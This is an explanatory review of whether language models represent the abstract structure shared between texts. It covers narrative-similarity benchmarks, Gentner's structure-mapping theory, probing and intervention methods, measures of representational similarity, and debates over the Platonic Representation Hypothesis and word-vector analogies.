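# Whether language models represent shared abstract structure between texts, and what the evidence shows

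## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. To make a prediction, it computes a good deal of information about the text, such as which noun a verb belongs to or what a passage is about. Shared abstract structure is harder to identify. Two texts can have the same plot, or the same relations between their parts, without sharing any names, objects or places. The question is whether a model represents this shared structure or only the words and topics that usually come with it.

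In an example that *Narrative Similarity* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) gave its annotators, Anna loses her purse, retraces her steps and cannot find it, and then Dan finds it and brings it back. The annotators had to say which of two other stories is closer to this one. In story A, Brian loses a backpack containing important documents and finds it himself after an hour of searching. In story B, Alex loses his engagement ring while swimming and searches for hours without success, until Karen pulls it up while magnet fishing and uses the engraved name to return it. The right answer is B because somebody else finds the lost item and returns it, as in Anna's story, even though a backpack is more like a purse than a ring is.

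A companion version of the example leaves Karen out. Nobody finds the ring, and the answer becomes A. (The printed explanation mistakenly has a third party finding Brian's backpack, but in the story he finds it himself.) Adding one sentence can therefore reverse the judgment without changing the topic. Annotators are told to ignore style, setting, period, names, length and level of detail. The examples come from a 2026 contest in SemEval, a series in which teams test language software on shared data. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026) defines the relevant similarity as one of abstract patterns of causality and progression. This similarity has no sharp boundary, since two annotators disagreed on about a third of the deliberately difficult cases.

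The hypothesis is that a language model represents the abstract structure a text shares with other texts as one of that text's features, much as a visual system represents an edge in a scene.

### The comparison with an edge

An edge detector compares neighboring pixels. In a row of six pixels with brightness 10, 10, 10, 80, 80, 80, subtracting each value from the one to its right gives 0, 0, 70, 0, 0, and the 70 marks the edge. A much brighter row, 110, 110, 110, 180, 180, 180, gives the same result. The detector thus computes something that no single pixel contains, and its output ignores the absolute brightness of the two sides. Later stages build contours and objects out of these outputs. The detector runs on every image, whether or not anyone has asked for edges.

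Carried over to text, the comparison yields four tests.

1. **Computed.** The model works the structure out from the text in front of it. A model trained on pages that call *West Side Story* a retelling of *Romeo and Juliet* could pair the two without working out either plot.
2. **Separable.** Some part of the model's internal state follows the structure and stays put when the names, objects and setting change. It also moves when the structure changes and the rest does not.
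3. **Used.** Later processing depends on that state, so that altering it alters what the model does in a predictable way.
4. **Unprompted.** The state arises when the model simply reads, without a request to compare or to look for a pattern.

The fourth test is the most demanding part of the comparison with vision, because even people do not pass it reliably. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes an experiment in which people had to argue a case by analogy and could draw on popular films they had seen. When the case resembled a film on the surface, 70 percent retrieved and used the film, compared with 30 percent when only the underlying situation matched. The experiment tested recall from long-term memory, which is harder than matching up two stories on the same page. Still, a model that missed a distant parallel until somebody asked about it would be failing as people often do, and the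 failure would not show that it lacked the structure.

### What "the same structure" means

Separating structure from content requires a way to tell which parts of a story are which. The usual one comes from the psychology of analogy. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) divides what a person knows about a situation into attributes and relations. An attribute is a statement about one thing, such as LARGE(*x*). A relation is a statement about two or more things, such as COLLIDE(*x*, *y*). Relations between other statements, such as CAUSE[COLLIDE(*x*, *y*), STRIKE(*y*, *z*)], are called higher-order relations.

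An analogy pairs each object $b_i$ in a familiar domain, the base, with an object $t_i$ in a new one, the target. This pairing by role is the *mapping*. Statements then cross over by three rules:

- Drop the attributes: $A(b_i)$ gives no reason to expect $A(t_i)$.
- Try to keep the relations: $R(b_i, b_j) \rightarrow R(t_i, t_j)$.
- When choosing among relations, prefer those that higher-order relations tie into a system. Gentner calls this the systematicity principle.

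Her running example is Rutherford's comparison of the atom with the solar system. The electron revolves around the nucleus as the planet revolves around the sun, but people don't conclude that the nucleus is yellow like the sun. The third rule explains why MORE MASSIVE THAN(sun, planet) carries over to the atom and HOTTER THAN(sun, planet) does not, although the two have the same form. Mass, unlike heat, belongs to a system with distance, attraction and revolution, in which changing one term changes the others. If the planet were more massive than the sun, for example, the sun would revolve around the planet.

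Sorting comparisons by what the two sides share gives the following kinds.

| Kind of comparison | Shared attributes | Shared relations | Gentner's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | many | many | Another solar system is like ours |
| Analogy | few | many | The atom is like the solar system |
| Abstraction | few, since the base has few to begin with | many | The atom is a central force system |
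| Mere appearance | many | few | A sunflower looks like the sun |
| Anomaly | few | few | Coffee is like the solar system |

A *distractor* is a text that resembles the source only in appearance and that an experimenter plants among the choices. A *far analogy* is one whose two sides have little surface similarity.

In this notation, Anna's story contains LOSE(Anna, purse), FIND(Dan, purse) and RETURN(Dan, purse, Anna). If we pair Anna with Alex, the purse with the ring and Dan with Karen, every statement has a counterpart. Brian's story can't be matched this way. Brian is both the loser and the finder, so Anna and Dan would both have to pair with him. The matching program in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (Forbus, Gentner and colleagues, 1998) does not allow this, because it requires each item on one side to pair with at most one item on the other. RETURN also has no counterpart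 in Brian's story.

The notation also shows how mild the example is. Brian's story still has a loss, a search and a recovery, so it is much more than a mere-appearance match, and Alex's story is hardly a far analogy, because a ring and a purse are both lost possessions. Another item in the guidelines seems to separate structure from surface more clearly, but its two matching stories share some wording. In one, explorers in a rainforest fight off an animal, fall ill with fever on the second day and reach an untouched pyramid. In the other, a crew crosses a barren planet to an untouched monolith. The distractor keeps the rainforest and drops the pyramid. In both matching stories, something attacks the rear of the party, which can "barely" fend it off. A program that counted shared phrases could use this overlap, so any test of a model needs materials without it.

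### Whether structure exists before the comparison

Structure-mapping begins with statements that somebody has already written down, such as FIND(Dan, purse). In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) objected that this starts too late. They complained that much of AI used hand-coded descriptions and so skipped high-level perception, by which they meant making sense of complex data at an abstract, conceptual level. Whoever describes both Anna's story and Alex's as a loss, a find and a return has already recognized most of what makes them alike. They also held that perception is inseparable from the rest of cognition, even in principle, so no "representation module" could supply a matching program with finished descriptions.

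Their favoured model was Copycat, a program by Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell that solves analogies between strings of letters. Mitchell's *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* defines analogy-making as a kind of perception in which different situations appear the same at some abstract level. Copycat's description of a string depends partly on the string being matched with it.

Forbus and colleagues replied that "seeing as" is an attractive metaphor, and one might well say Rutherford perceived the atom as a solar system, but the idea is too vague to be a technical proposal. They argued that the processes that build descriptions alternate with the processes that use them, and that researchers can still study each separately. Their program, the Structure-Mapping Engine, takes two sets of statements and proposes pairs of statements that might correspond. It discards the pairs that break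 the consistency rules, merges the rest into a few overall mappings, and scores those mappings by systematicity.

The complaint about hand-coding does not apply to language models, because they receive raw text. The dispute does affect where to look for structure. If structure forms only during comparison, a search might find no "returned by a stranger" state when a model reads Anna's story alone, even if the model compares plots very well. On the Forbus view, it is reasonable to look for such a state, though the view does not guarantee that a language model has one.

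### The parts of a model that matter here

A language model splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of *layers*. Hugging Face's *J-Space* sketches the standard design, the transformer, in which each layer has an attention block that moves information between token positions and another block that processes the information at each position. The attention block contains many *attention heads*, each of which copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. The list of numbers for a token at a given layer is its *hidden state*. The model uses the last token's hidden state at the top of the stack to compute a probability for every possible next token.

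When the model processes the word "returns" in Anna's story, attention heads can copy in information about Dan, the purse and Anna from earlier words. The hidden state at "returns" can therefore hold a relation that no single word contains, so the comparison with edges is at least mechanically possible.

Attention heads copy information only from earlier tokens to later ones. If a model processes Anna's story and then Alex's in a single run, the hidden states for Alex's story can depend on Anna's story, but those for Anna's story can't depend on Alex's. If it processes them in separate runs, the hidden states for each story can't depend on the other story.

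### Likeness, a shared component and a mapping

Reports that a model "sees" two texts as alike can mean any of three things, and the evidence each needs is different.

The weakest evidence is that two texts have similar hidden states. A researcher runs both texts through the model, condenses each text's hidden states into one list of numbers, and calculates how close the lists are. Shared structure could make them close, but so could shared vocabulary, topic, length or style.

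A stronger claim is that the two texts' hidden states share a separable component, one that can vary independently of the rest. In the simplest case, a hidden state is a sum, $h = s + c$, where *s* depends on the structure and *c* on the content, so Anna's and Alex's stories would have the same *s* and a different *c*. Real hidden states may not be simple sums, but a component can still be separable. Some evidence comes from relational puzzles, where *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a representation of relational structure separable from the identity of the entities. If *s* is small relative to *c*, two stories with the same plot can have hidden states that are far apart, so measuring only the total distance between them would miss the shared component.

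To hold a mapping, the model must also have some state that pairs Anna with Alex and Dan with Karen. Two stories can produce an identical component without the model ever having connected them. When the model reads the stories in separate runs, no state has access to both, so the model cannot hold a mapping between them and only the researcher compares them.

Work on vision still gives some reason to take mere likeness seriously. Edelman (1998), in *Representation is representation of similarities*, argued against the view that seeing a shape means mentally rebuilding its geometry, partly because people misjudge that geometry in a variety of tasks. In the article's 1996 preprint, he instead adopts psychologist Roger Shepard's notion of second-order isomorphism, in which the similarities among internal states correspond to the similarities among the things they represent. An individual state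 need not resemble the thing it represents. For the three stories, this would require the state for Anna's story to be closer to the state for Alex's than to the state for Brian's.

Two objections to this idea also apply to language models. *The notion of distal similarity is ill defined* (1998), a published commentary on Edelman, argues that similarity "in the world" has no clear definition, so the correspondence is between two descriptions. This seems right for plots, but it is harmless as long as researchers say which description they use, whether annotators' judgments or a theory such as Gentner's. The second objection is more damaging. *Second order isomorphism*, a later reinterpretation of Shepard's idea, attributes the idea's difficulties to its static representations and proposes giving them an active role. In a language model, the distances between representations may form an orderly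 pattern but have no effect on anything the model does.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Geometry, the measurement of distances and directions among hidden states, gives direct evidence about likeness. When the test texts vary structure and content independently, it can also suggest a separable component. It cannot show use, for the reason just given.

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property off hidden states, for instance whether the owner or somebody else finds the lost item. If it succeeds on new stories, the information is there. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats a probe's result as an upper bound on the relevant information that the model could use. That needs a qualification, because a weak probe can miss what is present. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) cites a decomposition by Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) that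 makes the point exactly. Write *Y* for the property and *H* for the hidden states. The probe's average prediction loss is then

$$\text{loss} = \text{entropy}(Y) - I(H;Y) + \text{probe error},$$

where the entropy is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, $I(H;Y)$ is the information that the hidden states carry about it, and the last term measures how far the probe falls short of the best possible reader. A high loss can come from missing information or from a bad probe.

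A probe's success is also ambiguous. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) notes that probes can beat chance even on linguistically meaningless noise. A plot probe may also have learned to detect a word rather than the plot, for example if every training story with a helpful stranger contains "returns". Training on stories about lost purses and testing on stories about, say, rescued sailors reduces that risk.

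An *intervention* changes hidden states while the model runs to test whether its behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. *Amnesic Probing* erased the information that a simple probe relies on and then measured the effect on the model's predictions. Its main result was that high probe accuracy does not imply that the model uses the information. Sometimes, though, the model does use what a probe finds. Othello-GPT is a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, and probes can read off whether each square is black, white or blank. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that the probes might have been using information that the model ignores. Researchers therefore altered the activations that the probes depended on, and the model's outputs changed accordingly.

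Philosophers have turned this pairing of methods into criteria. Harding (2023) requires that a state carry information about a property, that the system use this information for its task, and that the state be capable of misrepresenting the property. *Language Models as Models of Language* matches each criterion with a result: a successful probe, worse performance after the information is erased, and better performance after an intervention corrects a mistaken state. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the last criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure. Under either definition, the corrective experiment would be worth running on stories. If a model wrongly picks Brian, and pushing its state toward "somebody else found it" makes it pick Alex, a general disturbance of the model is unlikely to explain the change.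 However, Harding's criteria do not establish separability. An intervention is evidence of separability only if it leaves the names and objects intact, so that the model still identifies the item as a purse.

Behaviour shows what a model can do with a text. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most or all of the content words in passages with nonsense strings and asked models for the meaning. "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" came back as "He dragged a spare chair". With so few content words, the models must have relied heavily on structural patterns. The experiment does not show what internal state carried those patterns, or whether the models would have used them in the same way without being asked for the meaning. Conclusions from behaviour can also depend on the scoring method. *Probe with Participation Trophies* cites work by Niu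 and Penn (2020) in which conclusions about a model's grammatical knowledge changed with how the researchers compared its probabilities with human judgments.

Self-report is the weakest of the five. A model that says it noticed the common plot may be correct about the plot but have worked it out only when asked. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* makes a similar point about definitions of introspection that rest on accurate answers, since a model may reach those answers in ways quite unlike looking inward. Reports do sometimes follow internal states. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, inserted the activation pattern for a concept into Claude Opus 4.1, and in some trials the model reported an injected thought before it had mentioned the concept. Lindsey, one of the company's researchers, nevertheless called the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent", as VentureBeat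 reported. Better introspection would not make self-report suitable for the unprompted test, because asking a model whether it noticed a parallel already prompts it to look for one. Evidence on that test has to come from hidden states or from behaviour on some other task, such as continuing Alex's story from the point where he gives up the search.

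## How the similarity of internal states is measured

Geometric evidence is the easiest of these five kinds to obtain, because it needs only hidden states and some arithmetic, but it is also easy to misread. To get one vector per text, researchers usually average the text's hidden states at a given layer or keep only the last one. They then use cosine similarity to compare two texts within one model. Three other measures compare whole tables of similarities, so researchers can use them to compare one model with another, or a model with a hypothesis.

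### Cosine similarity

For two vectors $u$ and $v$,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}.$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their lengths make no difference.

Cosine similarity is misleading when all the vectors point in roughly the same direction. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for one plot and −1 for another, and the second coordinate is 10 for every text. Two texts with different plots then have the vectors (1, 10) and (−1, 10), and their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98, so they look nearly identical despite the difference in plot.

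Real language models have this problem, known as anisotropy. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) found that pairs of random sentences have an average cosine of 0.996 in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A single coordinate out of 768 holds 41 percent of the variance. In *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), Timkey and van Schijndel had already traced the effect to a few "rogue dimensions" that dominate the cosine between any two tokens. A cosine of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the typical cosine between unrelated texts in the same model.

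Removing the dominant directions makes cosine a better measure of similarity in some models. Parupudi tested nineteen models on sentence pairs with known similarity labels. In the nine models whose variance was concentrated in a few directions, the rank correlation between cosine and the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417 after he removed the top ten directions. Removing ten random directions had almost no effect. In the other ten models, removing the top ten lowered the correlation slightly because those directions carried useful information. Most models fine-tuned for comparing texts belong to this second group, and plain cosine works well on them. The ordinary language models covered in this report mostly have variance concentrated in a few directions.

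### Comparing tables of similarities

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts from a table $D_X$ of dissimilarities, for instance one minus the cosine, for every pair of texts. It lists the entries above the diagonal, does the same for a second table, and correlates the two lists by rank:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho_{\text{Spearman}}\big(\mathrm{vec}(D_X),\,\mathrm{vec}(D_Y)\big).$$

A high score means that both tables rank the pairs in about the same order, from most to least alike. In the Quanta Magazine article *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, New York University researcher Ilia Sucholutsky described this kind of comparison as "measuring the similarity of similarities". The second table can come from another model or from a hypothesis, such as "texts with the same plot are alike". Researchers also use the same RSA calculation to select attention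 heads and to compare models with brain recordings.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the sizes of the entries as well as their order. One subtracts the average vector from every text's vector and fills a table $K$ with the inner products of all pairs. Linear CKA is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_X(i,j)\,K_Y(i,j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_X(i,j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_Y(i,j)^2}},$$

which is simply the cosine between two tables. Large entries dominate the sum, so CKA mostly registers the broadest divisions among the items.

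The third measure, mutual nearest neighbours, ignores everything except who is close to whom. If $N_X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ texts nearest to text $i$ in model $X$, the score over $n$ texts is

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

If four of each text's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, the score is 0.4. The distances to those neighbours don't affect the score.

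The choice among these measures can change a conclusion. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared image models with language models on photographs and long captions, using the agreement between two image models as a ceiling. The image and language models reached 83 to 92 percent of that ceiling by CKA, but only 51 to 58 percent by RSA. The two kinds of model shared the broad divisions but differed in much of the finer ordering.

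### A worked example with invented numbers

Take four short texts that cross two topics with two plots.

- *Ring, helped*: a woman loses a ring at the market, and a stranger brings it back.
- *Ring, alone*: a woman loses a ring at the market and finds it herself.
- *Boat, helped*: a sailor drifts out to sea, and a passing crew tows him home.
- *Boat, alone*: a sailor drifts out to sea, repairs the engine and gets himself home.

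The cosines below are made up for illustration. Rank 6 marks the most similar pair.

| Pair | Cosine (invented) | Rank | Same topic | Same plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, helped / Ring, alone | 0.90 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Boat, helped / Boat, alone | 0.86 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Ring, helped / Boat, helped | 0.62 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Ring, alone / Boat, alone | 0.58 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Ring, helped / Boat, alone | 0.50 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
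| Ring, alone / Boat, helped | 0.47 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns give the predictions of two hypotheses, "same topic" and "same plot". Across all six pairs, the rank correlation is 0.83 with "same topic" and exactly 0 with "same plot". Taken alone, these correlations would suggest that the model represents topic but not plot.

Another researcher might keep only the four pairs that differ in topic. Among those, both same-plot pairs rank above both pairs that share nothing, and the correlation with "same plot" is 0.89. Both calculations are correct. In the full table, the two same-topic pairs take the top ranks, which happens to cancel the smaller effect of plot. Comparing only pairs that differ in topic removes the effect of topic.

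Even 0.89 is weak evidence with so few texts. If plot made no difference to the model, the labels "helped" and "alone" on the two ring stories would be interchangeable. Swapping them turns 0.89 into −0.89, so the result would be equally likely to be positive or negative. A serious test needs many topics, each with both plots. If the researcher had collected only ring stories with a helper and boat stories without one, "same topic" and "same plot" would make identical predictions, and any correlation would support both equally.

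### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known use of these measures is to compare different models with each other. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks trained on different data, and even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners know the world only by its shadows. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and the models are supposed to be recovering the reality that produces them.

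Their mathematical argument concerns an idealized world of discrete events. For certain learners that predict which observations occur close together, the best possible vectors $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ for two events satisfy

$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+\text{constant}.$$

The logarithm measures how much more often the two events occur together than they would by chance. If pictures and sentences each recorded every event one-to-one, both would have the same frequencies and therefore the same table of similarities. Real observations aren't one-to-one. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write and hard to photograph.

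Huh and colleagues fed captions from Wikipedia to language models and the matching pictures to vision models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours agreed with those of the vision models. The highest agreement score was 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the agreement was strong but obscured by noise, or poor.

### The missing baseline

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, asked what these scores would be if two models had nothing in common. In *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), published by her university, EPFL, Brbić said that two random models that have never seen any data should not come out as similar. Several of the usual measures still give such models scores that indicate similarity.

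One cause is width, the number of coordinates in each hidden state. With few items and many coordinates, accidental correlations are plentiful. For $n$ items and two independent sets of standardized random vectors with $d_x$ and $d_y$ coordinates, the quantity on which CKA depends has an expected size of

$$\frac{d_x\,d_y}{n-1},$$

when one might expect zero. After normalization, the chance level of CKA grows roughly as $d/n$. In the Wikipedia comparison that ratio went as high as 8. Mutual nearest neighbours has a chance level of only $k/(n-1)$, about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items, whatever the width.

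The other cause is depth. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two models should match, so they try every pair and report the best score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 pairs that could match by chance, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so their scores could rise with size even if they had learned nothing in common.

Gröger and colleagues supply the baseline with a permutation test:

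1. Find the best score over all pairs of layers, with each picture matched to its own caption.
2. Shuffle the captions so that the matches are random, using the same shuffle in every layer, and find the best score again.
3. Repeat this many times, and take as the threshold $\tau$ a score that chance exceeds at most 5 percent of the time.
4. Rescale the real score $s$ to $\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$.

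As an invented example, if the threshold is 0.50, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20 and a raw score of 0.45 becomes 0. The shuffled runs include the search for the best layers, so the threshold corrects for depth as well as width.

Gröger and colleagues then recalculated the similarity of 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that uses only short distances showed no similarity after calibration, so the models placed the same items near each other but not at similar distances. The researchers call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

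The calibration compares a score with what would be expected if there were no relationship at all, so two models that sorted texts purely by topic, ignoring plot, would pass easily. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped samples require restricted shuffles that preserve the grouping. For the ring and boat stories, that would mean swapping plots only within a topic, as in the coin toss above.

### How local is the surviving agreement?

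Koepke and colleagues argue that the surviving agreement shows that the models share broad categories but little finer detail. In a collection of 1,024 items, ten neighbours are the nearest 1 percent, and the nearest picture to a given car may just be some other car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items and kept $k$ at ten, agreement between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the same test, so the larger collection alone does not explain the drop. When $k$ was instead set to 1 percent of the collection, agreement between image and language models held steady.

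The tendency of more capable language models to agree more with vision models was also less general than it had looked. Among more recent language models, it did not hold when capability was measured with reasoning tests, though it partly held with tests closer to plain text prediction.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, that mutual nearest neighbours differs from CKA both in being local and in ignoring exact distances. To separate these two differences, the paper introduces a measure that is global but also ignores exact distances. For each model, it joins all the items into one network with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counts the links that two models share. After calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance, and larger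 models generally shared more.

You and colleagues then penalized links whose lengths differed between the models. With a penalty that cut a link's weight by about 60 percent for a 10 percent mismatch, the local score fell to 39 percent of its original value and the tree score to 35 percent. Any such penalty must lower the scores, so the more informative result is that the advantage of larger models also faded as the penalty became stricter. They conclude that models converge on which items go together, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

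However, the tree is a less global measure than it sounds. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. This may partly explain why the tree scores correlate at 0.968 with the nearest-neighbour scores. The main experiment also uses the same 1,024 captioned pictures as before, so it does not address Koepke and colleagues' point about sparse collections.

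Philosophical critics accept some of the measurements but question what they are evidence of. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) grants that models are aligned but argues that the shared "model of reality" in the idealized argument is a set of statistics, not a representation, so representations could not converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that without some criterion for what a representation is about, part of the alignment may be spurious correlation. Permutation tests can check whether the alignment is due to chance, but they can't determine what the aligned representations are about.

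### Why agreement between models does not show shared structure

A second model could give the four invented texts the same cosines as the first, but with the values for the two same-plot pairs and the two pairs that share nothing swapped. The effect of a shared plot on similarity would then be reversed between the two models. Yet every text's nearest neighbour would still be the other text on its topic, so mutual nearest neighbours with $k=1$ would give a perfect score of 1, and RSA would give 0.54. Most of the agreement these measures would show comes from topic.

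Even if the models agreed on all six pairs, both might have picked up the same surface cue, for instance that stories with a helper mention more people. Agreement shows that the models respond to something in common, and the choice of texts determines what that can be. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on both the model and the data fed into it, so the models alone are unlikely to explain the alignment.

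Most of the data in this debate concern things and kinds of things. Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2024), used some known pairs of images and words to rotate an image model's vectors to fit a language model's, then tested the fit on new concepts. For the best pair of models, a correct word was among the 100 nearest of 79,059 candidates for 64 percent of the concepts. A baseline that used only word length and frequency stayed below 1 percent. This is good evidence that the two kinds of model arrange concepts in partly similar ways. But the main test set consisted entirely of nouns, and each noun's vector was averaged over many sentences, which removes information about who did what to whom in a particular sentence.

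The term "relational structure" can also mislead. When You and colleagues write that it converges, they are referring to which samples are neighbours. The relations in Gentner's theory, such as FIND(Dan, purse), instead hold between elements inside one text. Two models could agree on the neighbours of every text without representing any relation of that kind.

### Similarity that the analyst computes and similarity that the model uses

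Researchers calculate all four measures from numbers copied out of the model. Later layers multiply hidden states by learned weights rather than computing cosines, and those weights can amplify directions that hardly affect the cosine. For example, the vectors (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.9998, but a later layer that multiplies the second coordinate by 100 would turn them into (10, 10) and (10, −10), which have a cosine of 0.

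Similarity scores can also stay the same when the model's computation changes. If the same rotation were applied to all the hidden states at one layer, every cosine and every table built from cosines or inner products would be unchanged. But the next layer's weights fit the original directions, so that layer would compute something different, and the model's output would probably be ruined.

Lampinen and colleagues, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), trained small networks to report two features of their input, which varied in how hard they were to compute. Simpler features accounted for more of the variance in the hidden states. As a result, two networks performing the same complex calculation on different inputs scored as less similar to each other under representational similarity analysis (RSA) than either did to a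 network that computed only simple features.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses the problem in deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by one matrix after another. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are two successive matrices, then for any invertible matrix $A$

$$W_2W_1=(W_2A^{-1})(AW_1).$$

The network on the right gives the same output as the one on the left for every input, but its hidden states are different, and so are the similarities among them. When hidden states can vary like this without changing the output, RSA scores between networks vary unpredictably, whether or not the networks compute the same function. RSA tracks function reliably only when extra constraints, such as keeping the weights as small as possible, leave a single possible table of similarities.

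## How models represent a relation between two words

The smallest structure that two texts can share is a relation between two words. For example, *hot* is to *cold* as *big* is to *small*, although the two pairs share no words. Research has produced two accounts of how a model might represent such a relation. In the older account, the relation is the offset between the two words' positions in the model's vector space. In the newer one, it is a vector that triggers a computation, so that the model outputs *cold* when given *hot*.

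### The parallelogram

Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, trace the older account to Rumelhart and Abrahamson, who proposed in 1973 that concepts are points in a mental space and relations are the differences between them. To complete "A is to B as C is to D", one takes the step from A to B and repeats it from C:

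$$D \approx B - A + C.$$

The four words then form the corners of a parallelogram. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe later revived the idea. They learn a single vector for each word from the words that appear near it in large amounts of text. In the best-known example, *king* − *man* + *woman* gives a vector close to the one for *queen*.

A small case with invented numbers shows how the arithmetic works. Suppose three coordinates describe every word:

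- *banana* = (5, 0, 1)
- *bananas* = (5, 0, 3)
- *cow* = (0, 5, 1)

The step from *banana* to *bananas* is (0, 0, 2), and adding it to *cow* gives (0, 5, 3). If *cows* has exactly that vector, the four vectors form a parallelogram. Real word vectors rarely match the sum exactly, so the answer is the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the sum.

If *cows* is instead at (2, 5, 1), the step from *cow* to *cows* is (2, 0, 0), which is at right angles to the step from *banana* to *bananas*. The cosines with the landing point are 0.94 for *cow*, 0.88 for *cows*, 0.26 for *bananas* and 0.10 for *banana*, so the nearest word is *cow*. But most evaluations rule out A, B and C as answers, which excludes *cow* and leaves *cows* as the nearest remaining word. This would count as a success even though the two steps do not match.

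### What the arithmetic test measures

This happens with real word vectors too. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested word2vec vectors on a standard set of fourteen kinds of analogy. When he allowed the words from the question as answers, the nearest word was C in 93 percent of cases and B in another 5 percent.

Linzen then excluded the question words from the possible answers and tested rules that ignore or misuse the step. Picking the nearest neighbour of C, without looking at A or B, gave the right answer for 70 percent of the plurals, and subtracting the step instead of adding it did so for 45 percent. These rules worked as often as they did because plural nouns tend to lie close to their singulars. Linzen also reversed the questions, which should make no difference if the same step leads both ways, but accuracy for well-known capitals and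 their countries fell from 90 to 53 percent.

The step does help. In the vectors Linzen examined most closely, the usual method beat the nearest-neighbour rule by 36 percentage points on average, and the simple rules did badly on superlatives such as *great* and *greatest*. A correct answer is therefore stronger evidence of a shared direction for some relations than for others. The strength of the evidence also depends on the words, since accuracy drops as the words in a question become less alike, according to *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey of the field.

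*Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) explains why the question words win by splitting the score into two parts. If every word vector has length 1, D beats C only when

$$(B-A)\cdot(D-C) > 1-\cos(C,D).$$

The left side measures how well the two steps agree, and the right side grows as D moves away from C. If the steps are equally long, the condition requires a cosine above 0.5 between them. The pairs of steps in the usual test sets don't agree well enough to meet it. But even a cosine of 0.3, for example, would be far higher than expected between random directions in a 300-dimensional space. The test is therefore too strict when it includes the question words, though excluding them makes it too lenient.

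Some relations, such as opposites, cannot form parallelograms. The step from *possible* to *impossible* would have to equal the step from *impossible* to *possible*. Only a step of length zero equals its own reverse, so the two words would need to have the same vector.

The parallelogram also matches human judgment better for some relations than for others. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) found this by comparing it with people's ratings of how similar two relations are. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020) studied the answers people give when they complete analogies. The parallelogram predicted the most popular answers, but ranking words by their closeness to C, the third word of the analogy, accounted better for the full range.

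### Good analogies and the models that produce them

Liu and colleagues asked whether the parallelogram is a bad theory of analogy or whether people are not very good at producing analogies. They gave the same 846 problems to six language models and collected 203,040 answers. People then rated, on a seven-point scale, how similar the relation between C and D was to the relation between A and B.

Raters scored answers from five of the six models higher than human answers, although the largest average difference was only 0.18 of a point. The models did best relative to people where their answers fitted the parallelogram better, as measured by the cosine between $B-A$ and $D-C$ in GloVe. They had no such advantage where their answers were closer to C. For example, models completed "diary is to person as crown is to" with *monarch*, which raters preferred to *king*, the best human answer.

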